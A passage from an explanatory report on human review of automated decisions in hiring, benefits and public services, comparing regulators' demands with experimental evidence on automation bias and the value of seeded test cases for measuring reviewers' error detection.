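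The ICO says employers can either make sure that a person considers each candidate properly, or accept that the decisions are solely automated and provide the safeguards the law requires. The second option may be more honest for a company that receives thousands of applications. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

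These findings are good evidence that a score can determine who gets a reviewer's attention. They don't show how many suitable people lost a chance of a job, because the ICO examined how managers handled applications, not whether the scores were right.

The legal boundary doesn't always match the risk of error either. In an example from ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*, an employer asks candidates whether they have a required qualification, and a tool rejects anyone who answers no. ICO doesn't treat this as automated decision-making under the new articles, because a person set the rule in advance and the tool only applies it to a yes-or-no answer. A qualified candidate who ticks the wrong box would still be rejected without anybody noticing.

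### How the demands compare with the experiments

Regulators' five most common demands have uneven support from the experiments described in earlier sections:

| Demand | Support | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access to all relevant information | Supported under conditions | Evidence that the algorithm lacks can help, as patient histories helped radiologists, but extra facts can raise confidence without raising accuracy |
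| Explanations | Supported under conditions | They help when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, and can otherwise make a wrong verdict more convincing |
| Clear interfaces | Supported under conditions | People notice more of what is visible without a click, but the layout experiments didn't test whether a neutral colour makes reviewers fairer |
| Warnings about bias | Little support for warnings alone | Warned reviewers checked more in the recruitment experiment but didn't choose better |
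| Power to override | Necessary but not sufficient | Participants in most experiments were free to reject wrong advice and often followed it |

ICO asks that reviewers have access to "all relevant data", while the Dutch authority and EDPS warn against giving them too much. An office can meet both demands if it lets a reviewer open all the relevant data but shows her only part of it at the start. However, ICO's managers seldom opened the answers of candidates marked red, although they could open every candidate's answers.

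Of the regulators' demands, Article 14's on automation bias has the weakest evidence behind it. It requires that reviewers can remain aware of the bias, but awareness may not be enough to resist it. Skitka's participants followed most of their aid's false instructions despite a warning, though she didn't compare them with people who weren't warned, so the warning may have helped a little. The EDPS cites research in which people who experienced a system's failures during training showed less automation bias. Such training is a stronger measure than an on-screen warning because it gives reviewers practice at recognising mistakes.

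Regulators also sometimes treat evidence of a problem as evidence for a remedy. EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI's suggestions. Radiologists at all levels of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. EDPS says suitable safeguards may include showing the AI's confidence, and its checklist includes confidence scores as a standard feature. But the experiment, as EDPS reports it, shows only that wrong suggestions reduce accuracy. In Jain and colleagues' study, showing a confidence score beside the verdict didn't protect raters from the system's errors.

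EDPS is more careful about explanations. It describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited, easily understood explanation. EDPS still recommends explanations, because a reviewer who doesn't know why a system flagged a case has little to check. The checklist leaves out most of this caution, and an institution could tick the box for plain-language reasons even if those reasons don't help its staff find errors.

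A reviewer can't correct anything without the power to override, so we don't need an experiment to justify giving her that power. But it helps only if she uses it. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Poland's public employment service sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

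A reviewer may also use the power to override for the wrong purpose. EDPS cites a study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They tended to put their company's interests before fairness, and an accessible override button wouldn't have changed that.

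### Why access doesn't prove that reviewers catch errors

A duty to make information available is easy to check. An inspector can open the benefits screen and confirm that the sisters' letter is in the documents tab. But the letter won't save anyone's rent money unless the officer opens it, understands why it matters, gives it more weight than the score and rejects the verdict.

Suppose the algorithm wrongly flags 50 claims, and each file contains a document that exposes the error. Officers open the document in 60% of these claims. When they open it, they see its importance 80% of the time. When they see its importance, they are persuaded 75% of the time, and 90% of those who are persuaded go on to override:

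60% × 80% × 75% × 90% = about 32%

The reviewers correct about 16 of the 50 errors, though the office made the decisive evidence available in every case. If the screen showed the document so that everybody read it, and the other percentages stayed the same, they would correct 27 and miss the other 23 for reasons unrelated to access.

Organisations can also count reviewers without knowing what the reviewers achieve. In 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, asked the country's tax administration about the tools it uses to select tax returns and other cases for attention. The annexes to the authority's letter, *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), record more than 100 such tools. The tax administration reported human intervention for over three-quarters of them, and the authority replied that it must now assess whether that intervention was meaningful.

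The final Dutch guidance recommends monitoring override rates, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the EDPS lists override frequency as a possible indicator. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS considers this figure a reason for concern but accepts that it may reflect trust in the tool. Like any agreement rate, it can't show whether the officers caught the system's errors.

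The checklist contains a better measure, the error detection rate. It also recommends regularly introducing artificial anomalies, a form of seeded case, and recording how accurately and quickly reviewers respond. Airport security already uses this technique. Software called Threat Image Projection adds fictional weapons to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times and immediately shows screeners whether they found them. The EDPS recommends the technique mainly to keep people alert, but it also shows how often reviewers who had the information noticed that something was wrong, which a list of available documents can't show.
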